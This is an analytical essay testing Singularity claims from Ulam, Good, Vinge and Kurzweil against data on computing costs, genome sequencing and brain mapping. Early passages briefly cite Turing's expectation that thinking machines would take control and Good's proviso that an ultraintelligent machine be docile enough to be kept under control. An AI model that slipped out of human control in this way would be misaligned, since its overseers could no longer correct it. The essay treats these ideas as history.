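# Is the Singularity an extrapolation of technology trends or an unfalsifiable expectation of omniscience and omnipotence?

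## What the Singularity is said to be

The Singularity is a predicted period of technological change too fast for people to foresee or control. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) causes it. Machines become good enough at engineering to design better machines, which then design even better ones, until humans can neither follow nor steer the process. Supporters think the growth in computing power already shows that it is coming. Opponents have called it pseudo-science or a religion. The debate is hard to follow because the word has been used for several different claims, and people on both sides tend to argue about whichever one suits them.

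### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The term comes from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary for his friend and fellow mathematician. *John von Neumann* summarizes, in a single sentence, a conversation between the two about ever faster changes in technology and ways of living. Ulam wrote only that the change "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. He did not mention thinking machines in that sentence.

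*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, cites a 1951 text in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. According to the timeline, the British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959. In his better-known 1965 version, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

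Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the two ideas in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium. He quoted both Ulam and Good, and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had normal progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. Once such intelligence exists, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four ways it could arise: a computer that wakes up, a large network that does the same, an interface so close that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected one of them within about thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved steadily.

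*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gave the idea its most popular form. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, described the Singularity as a period rather than an event, in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that human life is irreversibly transformed. He placed it near the end of a very long sequence that runs from atoms through DNA and brains to technology, with each stage building the next one faster. He expected people to merge with their machines, so the resulting civilisation would still be human. By the end of this century, he predicted, its nonbiological part would be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" than unaided human intelligence.

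### Four claims under one name

These texts contain four claims. The first is that technical change is accelerating. The second is that prediction fails beyond some point, much as an outside observer cannot see past a black hole's event horizon. The third, from Good, is that machines that design machines would set off an intelligence explosion. The fourth is that the result would be a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

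In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that the first three belong to different schools and gave each a mild and a strong form. The mild forms support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Strong acceleration holds that technology follows smooth curves, so future inventions can be dated fairly precisely. The strong event-horizon view holds that predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being as clever as it is, so nothing after its arrival is predictable. Extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) past the arrival of such minds to 2099 therefore contradicts Vinge's school. It also contradicts Good's, because machines that think at the speed of transistors would have no reason to keep to a timetable set by human engineers.

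This objection partly applies to Kurzweil. He extrapolates beyond the Singularity, and he says that looking past the event horizon is "difficult, although not impossible". In effect, he keeps the first claim intact and weakens the second.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report for a London think tank, divides the idea differently, concluding that all careful accounts share three ingredients: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson, one of the critics whom Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, the arrival of machine minds need not matter more than earlier jumps in complexity. *The Singularity is Nonsense*, an undated essay by Tim Tyler, takes a similar position. Tyler expects exponential growth to continue for a long time and superintelligence to emerge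 from it, but he rejects the idea of a special date. Human intelligence covers a wide range of scores, and machines are far ahead at some tasks and far behind at others, so he expects them to overtake people gradually. He also sees no reason for prediction to fail for all phenomena at once, since small uncertainties have always grown into large ones, at different speeds for different phenomena.

The same confusion came back in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, ABC News, 2026) defined the word as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, while *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026) defined it as AI that surpasses humans. Elon Musk agreed with Altman, according to Axios' *AI's architects say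 the next era of human history is here* (2026), arguing that AI is already superhuman at many things. The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, arguing that AI cannot yet make itself smarter. Both reasons could be true, since Musk's concerns superintelligence and the Sydney experts' concerns the intelligence explosion. By December, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Altman as saying that the world was on the eve of the Singularity. He may have retreated from his earlier claim, or he may have held the same opinion and used the word in a different sense.

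### Four kinds of growth

"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. In exponential growth, a quantity increases by a constant percentage per unit of time, so its doubling time stays fixed. In super-exponential growth, the percentage itself keeps rising. Singular growth is the extreme case, in which the quantity in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The table shows an imaginary quantity that starts at 1 under each rule, where t is the year.

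| Year | Exponential: 2^t | Super-exponential, always finite: 2^(t + t²/10) | Singular: 10/(10 − t) | S-curve with ceiling 100: 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 49 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 776 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 21,600 | 5 | 72 |
| 9.9 | 955 | 852,000 | 100 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,050,000 | no value | 91.2 |

The exponential column never reaches infinity, because 2^t is finite in every year, however distant. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity outgrows every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. An exponential curve has no such point. The column grows fourfold every two years from beginning to end, which is why Tyler says that no stretch of the curve differs much from any other. The position of the "knee" where Kurzweil says the curve turns explosive depends on the scale of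 the graph.

Kurzweil concedes that the Singularity is not a mathematical singularity. He writes that there is "no discontinuity, no rupture" and that growth rates stay finite, though so large that people without enhanced brains would experience a break. Even his "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, is finite at every date. So he uses the word as a metaphor, and Eden traces it to black holes rather than to mathematics.

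The singular column is the slowest of the four for most of the decade, so a model that goes to infinity can look unremarkable until shortly before it does. The S-curve has a ceiling, but up to about year 4 it is so close to the exponential that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. The two diverge clearly only as the S-curve nears its ceiling.

*Appendix L*, a critic's online supplement, confuses exponential growth with singular growth in its objection to Kurzweil. Kurzweil holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade. As an illustration, he says that twenty years' worth of progress at the pace of the year 2000 will take fourteen years, and the next twenty years' worth only seven. *Appendix L* keeps halving the waiting time until, after some 27 years, a century's change takes about eight hours, and it attributes this absurd result to exponential trends. But the total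 of a halving sequence that starts at fourteen years never exceeds 28 years, so the sequence describes singular growth. If the rate doubles every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and after 27 years a block still takes nearly three. The objection is a good one against singular growth but does not apply to the rule Kurzweil stated, although his figures of fourteen and seven years invite the misreading.

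### Extrapolation or article of faith

Someone who regards the Singularity as an extrapolation would argue that information technology has improved by a large and fairly steady percentage every year for decades, through wars and recessions, and that if the measured trends continue, they will lead past the human level. The argument does not involve infinity. No known law makes the human brain the limit of what matter can do, and machines already help to design machines. In this account, people find the conclusion incredible because they picture the future as a straight line, which Kurzweil calls the "intuitive linear" view, and anyone who thinks the trends will stop should say where and why.

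A critic would answer that the trend lines measure calculations, while the conclusion is about minds. Nothing that happens seems to count against the prediction, because slow progress can be called the flat part of the curve, fast progress can be called the knee, and no one can check what lies past the event horizon. The critic would add that believers fill this gap with a being that knows everything and can do anything. Much in Kurzweil's book supports this charge. His machines master all the knowledge of the civilisation, extend their own capacities "without limit" and eventually saturate the universe with intelligence, perhaps after finding a way round the speed of light. The same list of principles does name a limit, the computation that the available matter and energy can support. Vinge, in a passage about obedient machines, imagined a universe of "benevolent gods". Yudkowsky was already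 complaining in 2007 that outsiders heard only "geek religion".

The critic's main charge is that the Singularity is unfalsifiable, a term whose definition goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, which would then count against it.

At least one version meets that standard in part. Vinge predicted that if machines could not think, or if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, hardware performance would begin to level off early in the 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement needs. There would be very powerful computers and a golden age, but progress would end. Kurzweil's definition meets the standard less well. He defines the Singularity as change so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life, which Tyler calls "not much of a prediction" because it has happened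 already. The charge in the title may therefore hold for only some of the four claims.

### The steps from trend to superintelligence

Kurzweil sets out his principles in a long list, which also takes in nanotechnology and virtual reality. Stripped of those, and joined to Good's argument, the route from a trend line to a superintelligence looks like this:

1. Computing power keeps growing exponentially, until machines have at least as much of it as a human brain.
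2. Sensors and scanners improve in the same way and supply the data that machines need. Kurzweil's chief example is brain scanning, which he expected to show engineers how the brain works so that they could copy it.
3. Machines as capable as human engineers gain access to their own designs and improve them, and each round makes the next one faster, so that growth speeds up instead of petering out.
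4. What rises from round to round is intelligence, and intelligence is the kind of thing that can rise far above the human level.
5. The loop starts in practice, with AI systems taking over the research that produces AI systems.
6. A far more intelligent machine can turn its lead into knowledge and power, because the limits that bind any mind lie well above the human level.

Trend lines like those Kurzweil collected are direct evidence about only the first two steps. The other four need different evidence, and the conclusion requires all six. If each step has a four in five chance and the steps are independent, the whole chain has about a one in four chance. But independence is a crude assumption, because success at one step may make the next more likely. Vinge's biological route to superhuman intelligence also does not depend on this chain.

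## The growth of computing power and what it can predict

Kurzweil's main evidence that computing power keeps growing exponentially is a graph covering about a hundred years that shows how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy. In the comments under *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), a blog post by the economist John Quiggin, Tyler Emerson defended Kurzweil's book and listed the five technologies behind the data: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Machines of all five kinds lie close to one rising line.

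### The law of accelerating returns

The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this axis, and super-exponential growth appears as a line that bends upwards. This is the right axis for checking whether growth has been steady, but it also makes errors hard to see. When the axis spans many powers of ten, a machine with half or twice the predicted performance still seems to be on the line.

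Moore's law covers only the latest part of the graph, and people have revised it more than once. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) recounts that the original 1965 version had the number of transistors on a chip doubling every year. David House, an Intel executive, later changed the doubling time to 18 months, and Gordon Moore himself changed it to two years in 1975. Moore eventually predicted that the trend would end around 2015, and Kurzweil predicted that it would end before 2020.

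Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the end of Moore's law would not matter much. Each stage of technology supplies the tools to build the next, so progress speeds up. When one way of computing nears its limit, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. According to Emerson, Kurzweil's favourite candidate for the sixth such technology was the carbon nanotube.

Computing power could grow much further before reaching physical limits. Emerson cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that one kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10^50 calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer that Japan was planning in 2005 would have managed 10^16. Lloyd's figure is an upper bound, so it shows that this physical limit won't stop the trend soon, but not that engineers will find a way to achieve the remaining 34 powers of ten.

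### Current figures

The nearest modern match to Kurzweil's measure comes from the research group Epoch AI, which divides the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Growth over a longer period is similar. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016 and has about 200 times the computing power, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar.

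Total computing power is growing faster than that because buyers are also spending more. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. In Epoch's price data, quarterly spending on the sampled chips rose from about $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. That is a factor of 2.7, and performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold over the same period. So roughly half of the growth in computing power in that sample came from better chips and half from larger budgets.

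Developers have increased the computation used to train individual models even faster. Using Epoch's database, Our World in Data estimated that for notable models it has multiplied by about 4.3 every year since 2010. However, about half of those models have no computation figure, and many of these are among the newest leading systems.

All of these series measure inputs to AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, instead tracked a measure of output, the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. By their comparison, this cost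 fell six times as fast as the price of computing, so most of the decline must come from better models and software, or from competition between sellers.

| Series | Change per year | Doubling or halving time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | up 1.49-fold | 1.7 years | price of an input |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 (Juniewicz and You) | up 2.5-fold | 9 months | amount of an input |
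| Computation used to train notable models, since 2010 (Our World in Data) | up 4.3-fold | under 6 months | amount of an input |
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | down 13-fold | just over 3 months | price of a result |

The last row shows how quickly a level of performance becomes cheap once some AI system has achieved it, but it doesn't show how much better next year's best performance will be. A reader who replied to Roodman and Bye also pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in price.

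Even among inputs, the growth rate depends heavily on the measure chosen, so someone who wants to show rapid growth can usually find a measure that does. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put growth at 3.3-fold a year because it counted the whole stock of chips rather than each quarter's sales, and used data going back to 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

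### Why early data hide the ceiling

Modis's central objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. He argues that natural growth follows an S-curve because its speed depends on both how much growth has already happened and how much is still possible. Growth slows to a stop as the amount still possible runs out.

Kurzweil concedes this but puts the ceiling so far ahead that it makes no practical difference. We cannot tell from the data which of them is right. An S-curve that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000 will have reached 1,000E/(E + 999) when an exponential with the same initial growth rate has grown by a factor E.

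| Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 200 | 167 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 909 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 990 | 99% |

After hundredfold growth, the S-curve is only 9% below the exponential. Even that gap would be hard to see in practice, because analysts have to estimate the growth rate from the same data. If the quantity doubles every two years, hundredfold growth takes about 13 years, and underestimating the annual growth rate by one percentage point, at 40.4% instead of 41.4%, would account for the whole gap. By comparison, Epoch's confidence interval for chip prices is thirty percentage points wide.

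Kurzweil supports some of his trends with r², the usual measure of fit, which reaches 1 when two sets of values rise and fall in perfect proportion. Modis objects that a curve can have a high r² and still describe the data poorly. For example, a nearly flat line and a nearly vertical one correlate perfectly, though neither fits the other.

The S-curve in the table shows the danger of extrapolating from a good exponential fit. A straight line fitted on a logarithmic scale to seven evenly spaced readings, from the start of the curve to half its ceiling, has an r² of 0.996, which most people would take as proof of exponential growth. But if the line is extended for the same length of time again, it overshoots the true value about 360-fold.

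Modis's own example is the gross domestic product of the United States, which Kurzweil treated as exponential. Modis compared an exponential with an S-curve using chi-square, which adds up the squared distances between curve and data, each scaled by its expected error. The total was 3,250 for the exponential and 1,112 for the S-curve. This favours the S-curve, but part of the gap is to be expected, because an S-curve has an extra adjustable number, its ceiling, and so nearly always fits somewhat better. Both totals are also large for a series of some eighty annual figures, so neither curve seems to describe the economy well.

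### Where Modis overreaches

Modis argues that the ceiling is low, though if early data cannot reveal a ceiling, they cannot show that it is low. He takes Kurzweil's "knee" to be the moment when growth begins to have a serious impact on society. A process that has reached less than a tenth of its final size is too small to have such an impact, Modis says, like a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. He concludes that if the impact is already serious, no more than about ten- or fourteenfold growth can remain. He finds support in American oil production, the world's population and transistor counts, where he puts the knee at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling.

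But he had not observed the ceiling for transistors. He assumed that Moore's law had at most three doublings left, a factor of eight, and so put the present level at an eighth of the maximum. The 37-fold gain in cost-effectiveness between the P100 and the GB300 measures something different from his transistor counts, but it fits badly with the idea that the growth of computing was nearly over by 2012.

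His record with S-curves is mixed. He fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and correctly predicted that they would level off at a little over 2% of all deaths in the mid-1990s. He also fitted one to the spread of the internet and concluded that outside the United States and the European Union, the share of people online would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33%. Well over half the people there are now online. An S-curve can forecast well once the data show growth slowing, as the AIDS figures presumably did, but before then its ceiling is mostly a guess.

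Modis's objection to the milestones is stronger, because he collected them. An early and important graph in Kurzweil's book uses Modis's list of turning points from the Big Bang to the internet, which seem to come at ever shorter intervals. Modis made the list by grouping 302 events from fifteen timelines into 28 milestones. He now lists several faults in the data: only twelve of the timelines were independent, one had no dates until he added them, another consisted of his own guesses, and some entries came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet.

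Modis assumed that all milestones are equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The amount of change is then one divided by the gap, so the choice of milestones determines the curve. His exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, followed by one every six days from 2022 and an infinite amount of change within a year. Because the gaps halve each time, this growth is singular in calendar time, even though it is exponential in the number of milestones. An S-curve through the same points put the next milestone in 2033. If the AI of the 2020s counts as a milestone, it came too late for the exponential fit and too early for the S-curve.

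Modis also wonders whether there is any acceleration at all. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so any list of important events will cluster near the time it was written. For example, an acquaintance told him that he should have included Facebook in his list.

This removes the support for extending the graph of calculations per $1,000 backwards into a law of cosmic history. It does not affect the graph itself, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of what was important.

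### Whether S-curves can add up to an exponential

Kurzweil's defenders have a good answer to the S-curve objection. They say that each technology does level off, but a new one starts before the old one is finished, so the total keeps rising exponentially. That can happen, but only under fairly demanding conditions. If a new S-curve arrives every twenty years and each adds the same amount, the total rises in a straight line. For exponential growth, each ceiling has to exceed the last by a constant factor, as with ceilings of 1,000, a million and a billion. The next technology also has to be ready on time. If computing power doubles every two years and the next technology is ten years late, the total ends up at 1/32 of the trend level and stays at that fraction unless growth speeds up later.

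Roodman and Bye's data contain a small example of the pattern. When an AI system first reaches a given score, the cost of achieving that score is falling 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling only 4.7-fold a year. The average rate stays high because new scores keep entering the sample while the cost declines for older ones slow down.

Modis replies that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Each small curve is a product's life cycle, and these cycles are longest near the middle of the large curve. He estimates that when they shrink to a third of their former length, the technology is about 87% of the way to its ceiling. But his table shows cycles of the same length when the technology is only 13% of the way there. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the longest cycle has passed.

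It is also unclear where the large curve ends. Modis fits the world's population since 1900 with an S-curve that was already bending by the 1980s. He then fits the population since the time of Christ and gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around 2700, give or take 75%. He thinks both could be right, with further S-curves to come after the present one, and a defender of Kurzweil could make the same argument about computers.

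### From computing power to everything else

Even a perfect exponential in computing might change less than Kurzweil expects. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) compared his own life with his grandmother's. Between her birth in the 1880s and her death in the 1960s, she saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen mainly the information age and the birth-control pill. Quiggin noticed a similar contrast when he ordered Kurzweil's book. He could download many other books in minutes, but this one took six weeks to reach Australia, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time.

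Readers of Nordmann's article answered with long lists of inventions since the 1950s, from pacemakers and brain scans to satellite navigation. One reasonably asked what measure he was using. The same objection applies to the milestones in Kurzweil's graph, since both men chose the inventions that seemed important to them. The fall in child mortality is better evidence because it is a measurement. Another reader raised a more damaging objection, that the Singularity does not require all technology to accelerate, only enough computing power for a machine that can improve itself. Nordmann's argument therefore weakens the claim that change in general is speeding up, but hardly affects the case for an intelligence explosion.

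Quiggin put the same observation in economic terms. When computing gets cheaper, people use more of it, and the elasticity of demand measures how much more. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1, people use twice as much and spend the same as before. With an elasticity of 1.5, they use 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less.

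If elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free, but its share of the economy shrinks, and its contribution to overall growth shrinks roughly in proportion. If elasticity is above 1, digital methods take over more and more of the economy, and those parts begin to improve as fast as computers do. Quiggin's example is communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. The familiar growth of about 3% a year continues only if elasticity stays very close to 1, a balance Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

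Quiggin could think of one reason why it might stay there. In problems such as weather forecasting, each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computing power. Performance then rises with the logarithm of computing power, so exponential growth in computing power produces linear improvement in results. (Quiggin called such problems "polynomial", which a commenter corrected, but the argument does not depend on the word.) Modis expects people to stop wanting more computing power, as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators, at least 25 orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's ultimate figure.

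In October 2026, after reading a new debate about AI and economic growth, Quiggin republished the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). The article behind that debate, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), shows how much faster computing can grow than economic output. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 or 5% as a more reasonable guess.

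The evidence on elasticity is mixed. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the units of text in which companies sell AI services, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. This suggests high elasticity, but AI systems also improved during the period, and people buy more of a better product even at the same price. In November, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) linked to a chart of flattening spending on tokens. Quiggin wrote that "no one can tell for sure", but thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform coding, mathematics and a few other fields and leave most of the economy unchanged.

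### How much a trend supports without a known cause

In 2005 Emerson argued that, given a century of data, anyone who expects the trend to stop bears the burden of proof. Another commenter replied that "a lot of things keep happening for hundreds of years and then stop". The record's usefulness for prediction depends on how far ahead one wants to look.

Extrapolating the exponential is quite useful for the near future. Suppose that computing is actually on the S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and has just reached the row for hundredfold growth. A forecast of one more doubling of the exponential will be about 20% too high, while a forecast of ten more doublings will be too high by a factor of about 100.

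For the distant future, the number of times a new technology took over is more important evidence than the hundred years of data points. Computing has used five technologies, so this has happened four times. The mathematician Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of another success when the past record is the only evidence. After four successes in four attempts, it gives a five in six chance of a fifth, and a five in eight chance of three more in a row. Even these estimates are generous, because people draw such graphs for technologies that kept improving. The speed of ordinary travel rose as horses gave way to trains, then propeller aircraft, then jets, but it stopped rising around 1960.

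Knowing the cause of the trend would be better evidence than its past record, because it would show what could stop the trend. Nordmann identifies part of the cause. The semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law as its road map and spent vast sums on keeping up with it, which helped make the prediction true. This explains why the growth has been so regular, and it means the trend depends on companies' willingness to keep spending. Kurzweil's explanation fits the evidence less well. No sixth technology has replaced the integrated circuit, yet performance per dollar has kept growing because engineers kept finding ways to get more out of chips.

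Knowing what causes a trend makes its limits easier to find. Half of the recent growth in AI computing came from larger budgets. Spending in Epoch's sample grew by about 75% a year over 2024 and 2025. Ten more years at that rate would raise it from about $240 billion a year to about $65 trillion, roughly half of what the world now produces, so spending growth will have to slow long before then. No similar calculation shows when the improvement of chips, which accounts for the other half, will have to slow.

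However, the argument for superintelligence may not need much more growth in computing power. The highest figure for the human brain that Emerson quoted from Kurzweil's book is 10^19 calculations per second. If one 8-bit operation counts as one calculation, AI chips with that peak speed cost about $57 million at the average prices of late 2025, and buyers spent a thousand times as much in a single quarter. Performance per dollar would have to double about sixteen more times before $1,000 could buy the same power, and the trend alone cannot be trusted that far. But a large company can already afford the hardware, so if Kurzweil's estimate of the brain is anywhere near right, something other than computing power is still missing.

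## The growth of sensing and the supply of data about the world

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) calls computing power a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level machines. They would also need software, by which Kurzweil meant both how a mind is organised and what it knows. He expected better measuring instruments to supply much of both.

He called copying the brain's methods from scans the "most compelling scenario". Computers would gain knowledge of the world by reading all its literature, then collecting facts for themselves on the web and in the physical world. In a transcript from the Computer History Museum (2013), he lists brain data and the number of DNA bases read each year among the quantities that grow exponentially.

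He cited the Human Genome Project as a precedent. When it began, critics pointed out that it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speeds of the time, yet it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. He expected brain scanning to speed up in the same way.

### The price of a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* puts the cost per human genome at about $95 million in September 2001, $3 million in January 2008 and $500 in May 2022. On average, the cost halved every 14 months, a faster improvement than that of AI chips, whose performance per dollar has recently doubled every 1.7 years.

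The average includes a period of much faster decline. In January 2008, NHGRI explains, the centres switched to a second generation of sequencing machines, and costs fell far faster than Moore's law would suggest. By July 2011, according to *Sequencing the Connectome* (2012), reading a million bases cost ten cents. A human genome has about 3,000 million bases, and the new machines had to read each of them about thirty times, so a genome cost roughly $9,000. The cost had halved every five months for three and a half years. The paper stated that another hundredfold fall over the next few years "would not be surprising", but the next 18-fold fall took almost eleven years.

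The institute's published series ends in 2022, and later figures are mostly companies' advertised prices. *Multi-Omics Profiling for Health* puts Ultima Genomics' price at $100 per genome in 2022, and Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October 2026. At that rate the price halves about every six years. Few laboratories pay so little. A 2025 review, *Next-Generation Sequencing in Infectious-Disease Diagnostics*, gives about $600 for many research projects, and $200 on one of the newest machines when it is fully used. A clinical test costs about $3,400 because it includes data processing, storage and interpretation, so most of that cost would remain even if the $200 fell to zero.

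### Scanning living brains

Kurzweil told an audience of radiologists that the resolution of noninvasive brain scans had been doubling every year, according to AuntMinnie's *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence*. A magazine article that mez (2001) quoted on an internet forum put the doubling time at 12 months for resolution per unit of volume and 26 months for scanning speed.

Scanning speed has since kept up with the second figure, but resolution has not kept up with the first. *T1-weighted in vivo human whole brain MRI dataset* (Lüsebrink, Sciarra and colleagues, 2017) reported an eight-hour magnetic resonance scan of a living person's brain. The scan was made up of cubes 0.25 mm wide, far finer than any earlier structural scan of a whole living brain. In 2026 *Design of an 8-Channel Transmit 32-Channel Receive 11.7T Head Coil* reported a 25-minute scan with cubes 0.2 mm wide.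 The volume of each cube had halved in nine years, whereas yearly doubling would have made it about 500 times smaller. Speed rose 19-fold, or about one doubling every 26 months. The two scans are of different types, so the comparison is rough, but that can hardly explain the gap between a 2-fold and a 500-fold reduction.

Stronger magnets give MRI scanners a clearer signal, but magnet strength has increased slowly. *Commissioning of the Iseult CEA 11.7 T whole-body MRI* dates the first very strong scanner, at 8 tesla, to 1998. The 2026 scan, 28 years later, used 11.7 tesla, about 46% more. Two other scanners of that strength each need more than 700 tons of iron shielding.

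A cube 0.2 mm wide still contains about 130 neurons, judging by the number researchers identified in a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Synapses, the connections between neurons, are much smaller. Microscopists map them at a resolution of around 10 nanometres, which is 20,000 times finer in each direction, or 43 doublings by volume. Reaching that resolution would take 43 years at Kurzweil's rate and about four centuries at the rate since 2017. Kurzweil expected that by about 2030 robots the size of blood cells would avoid the problem by scanning the brain from inside its capillaries.

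### Mapping dead ones

Researchers who want every connection therefore work on dead tissue. They fix a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome.

The first wiring diagram of a whole nervous system, completed in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The largest complete one covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, which have 166,700 neurons according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026). For mammals, only fragments of the brain have been mapped. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 120,000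 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain.

Researchers have also imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, but that is only 0.00007% of the brain, and they have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the sample. Kurzweil expected complete maps of the human brain by the third decade of this century. To map the whole brain by the end of 2030, researchers would have to double the mapped volume about every ten weeks. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 100 billion neurons that Kurzweil attributes to the human brain would cost $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a fish.

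### How the trends compare with computing

A connectome shows how neurons are connected, but not what they do. For that, researchers need sensors in a living brain, and the oldest kind is the electrode, which detects voltage. According to *Mutual generation in neuronal activity across the brain via deep neural approach*, the number of neurons researchers can monitor at once has doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Progress has been faster lately. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the number of neurons multiplied by the sampling rate has increased a hundredfold since 2008, with much of the increase coming from optical methods.

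| Series | Period | Change | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 2023–2025 | up 49% a year | 1.7 years |
| Cost per genome | 2001–2008 | $95 million to $3 million | 1.3 years |
| Cost per genome | 2008–2011 | $3 million to $9,000 | 5 months |
| Cost per genome | 2011–2022 | $9,000 to $500 | 2.6 years |
| Detail of living-brain scans, by volume | 2017–2026 | 0.25 mm to 0.2 mm cubes | over 9 years |
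| Neurons in the largest complete connectome | 1986–2026 | 302 to 166,700 | 4.4 years |
| Cost per mapped neuron | 1986–2025 | $16,500 to $100 | 5.3 years |
| Neurons recorded at once | since the 1950s | roughly a thousandfold | 7 years |
| Neurons recorded × sampling rate | 2008–2025 | a hundredfold | 2.6 years |

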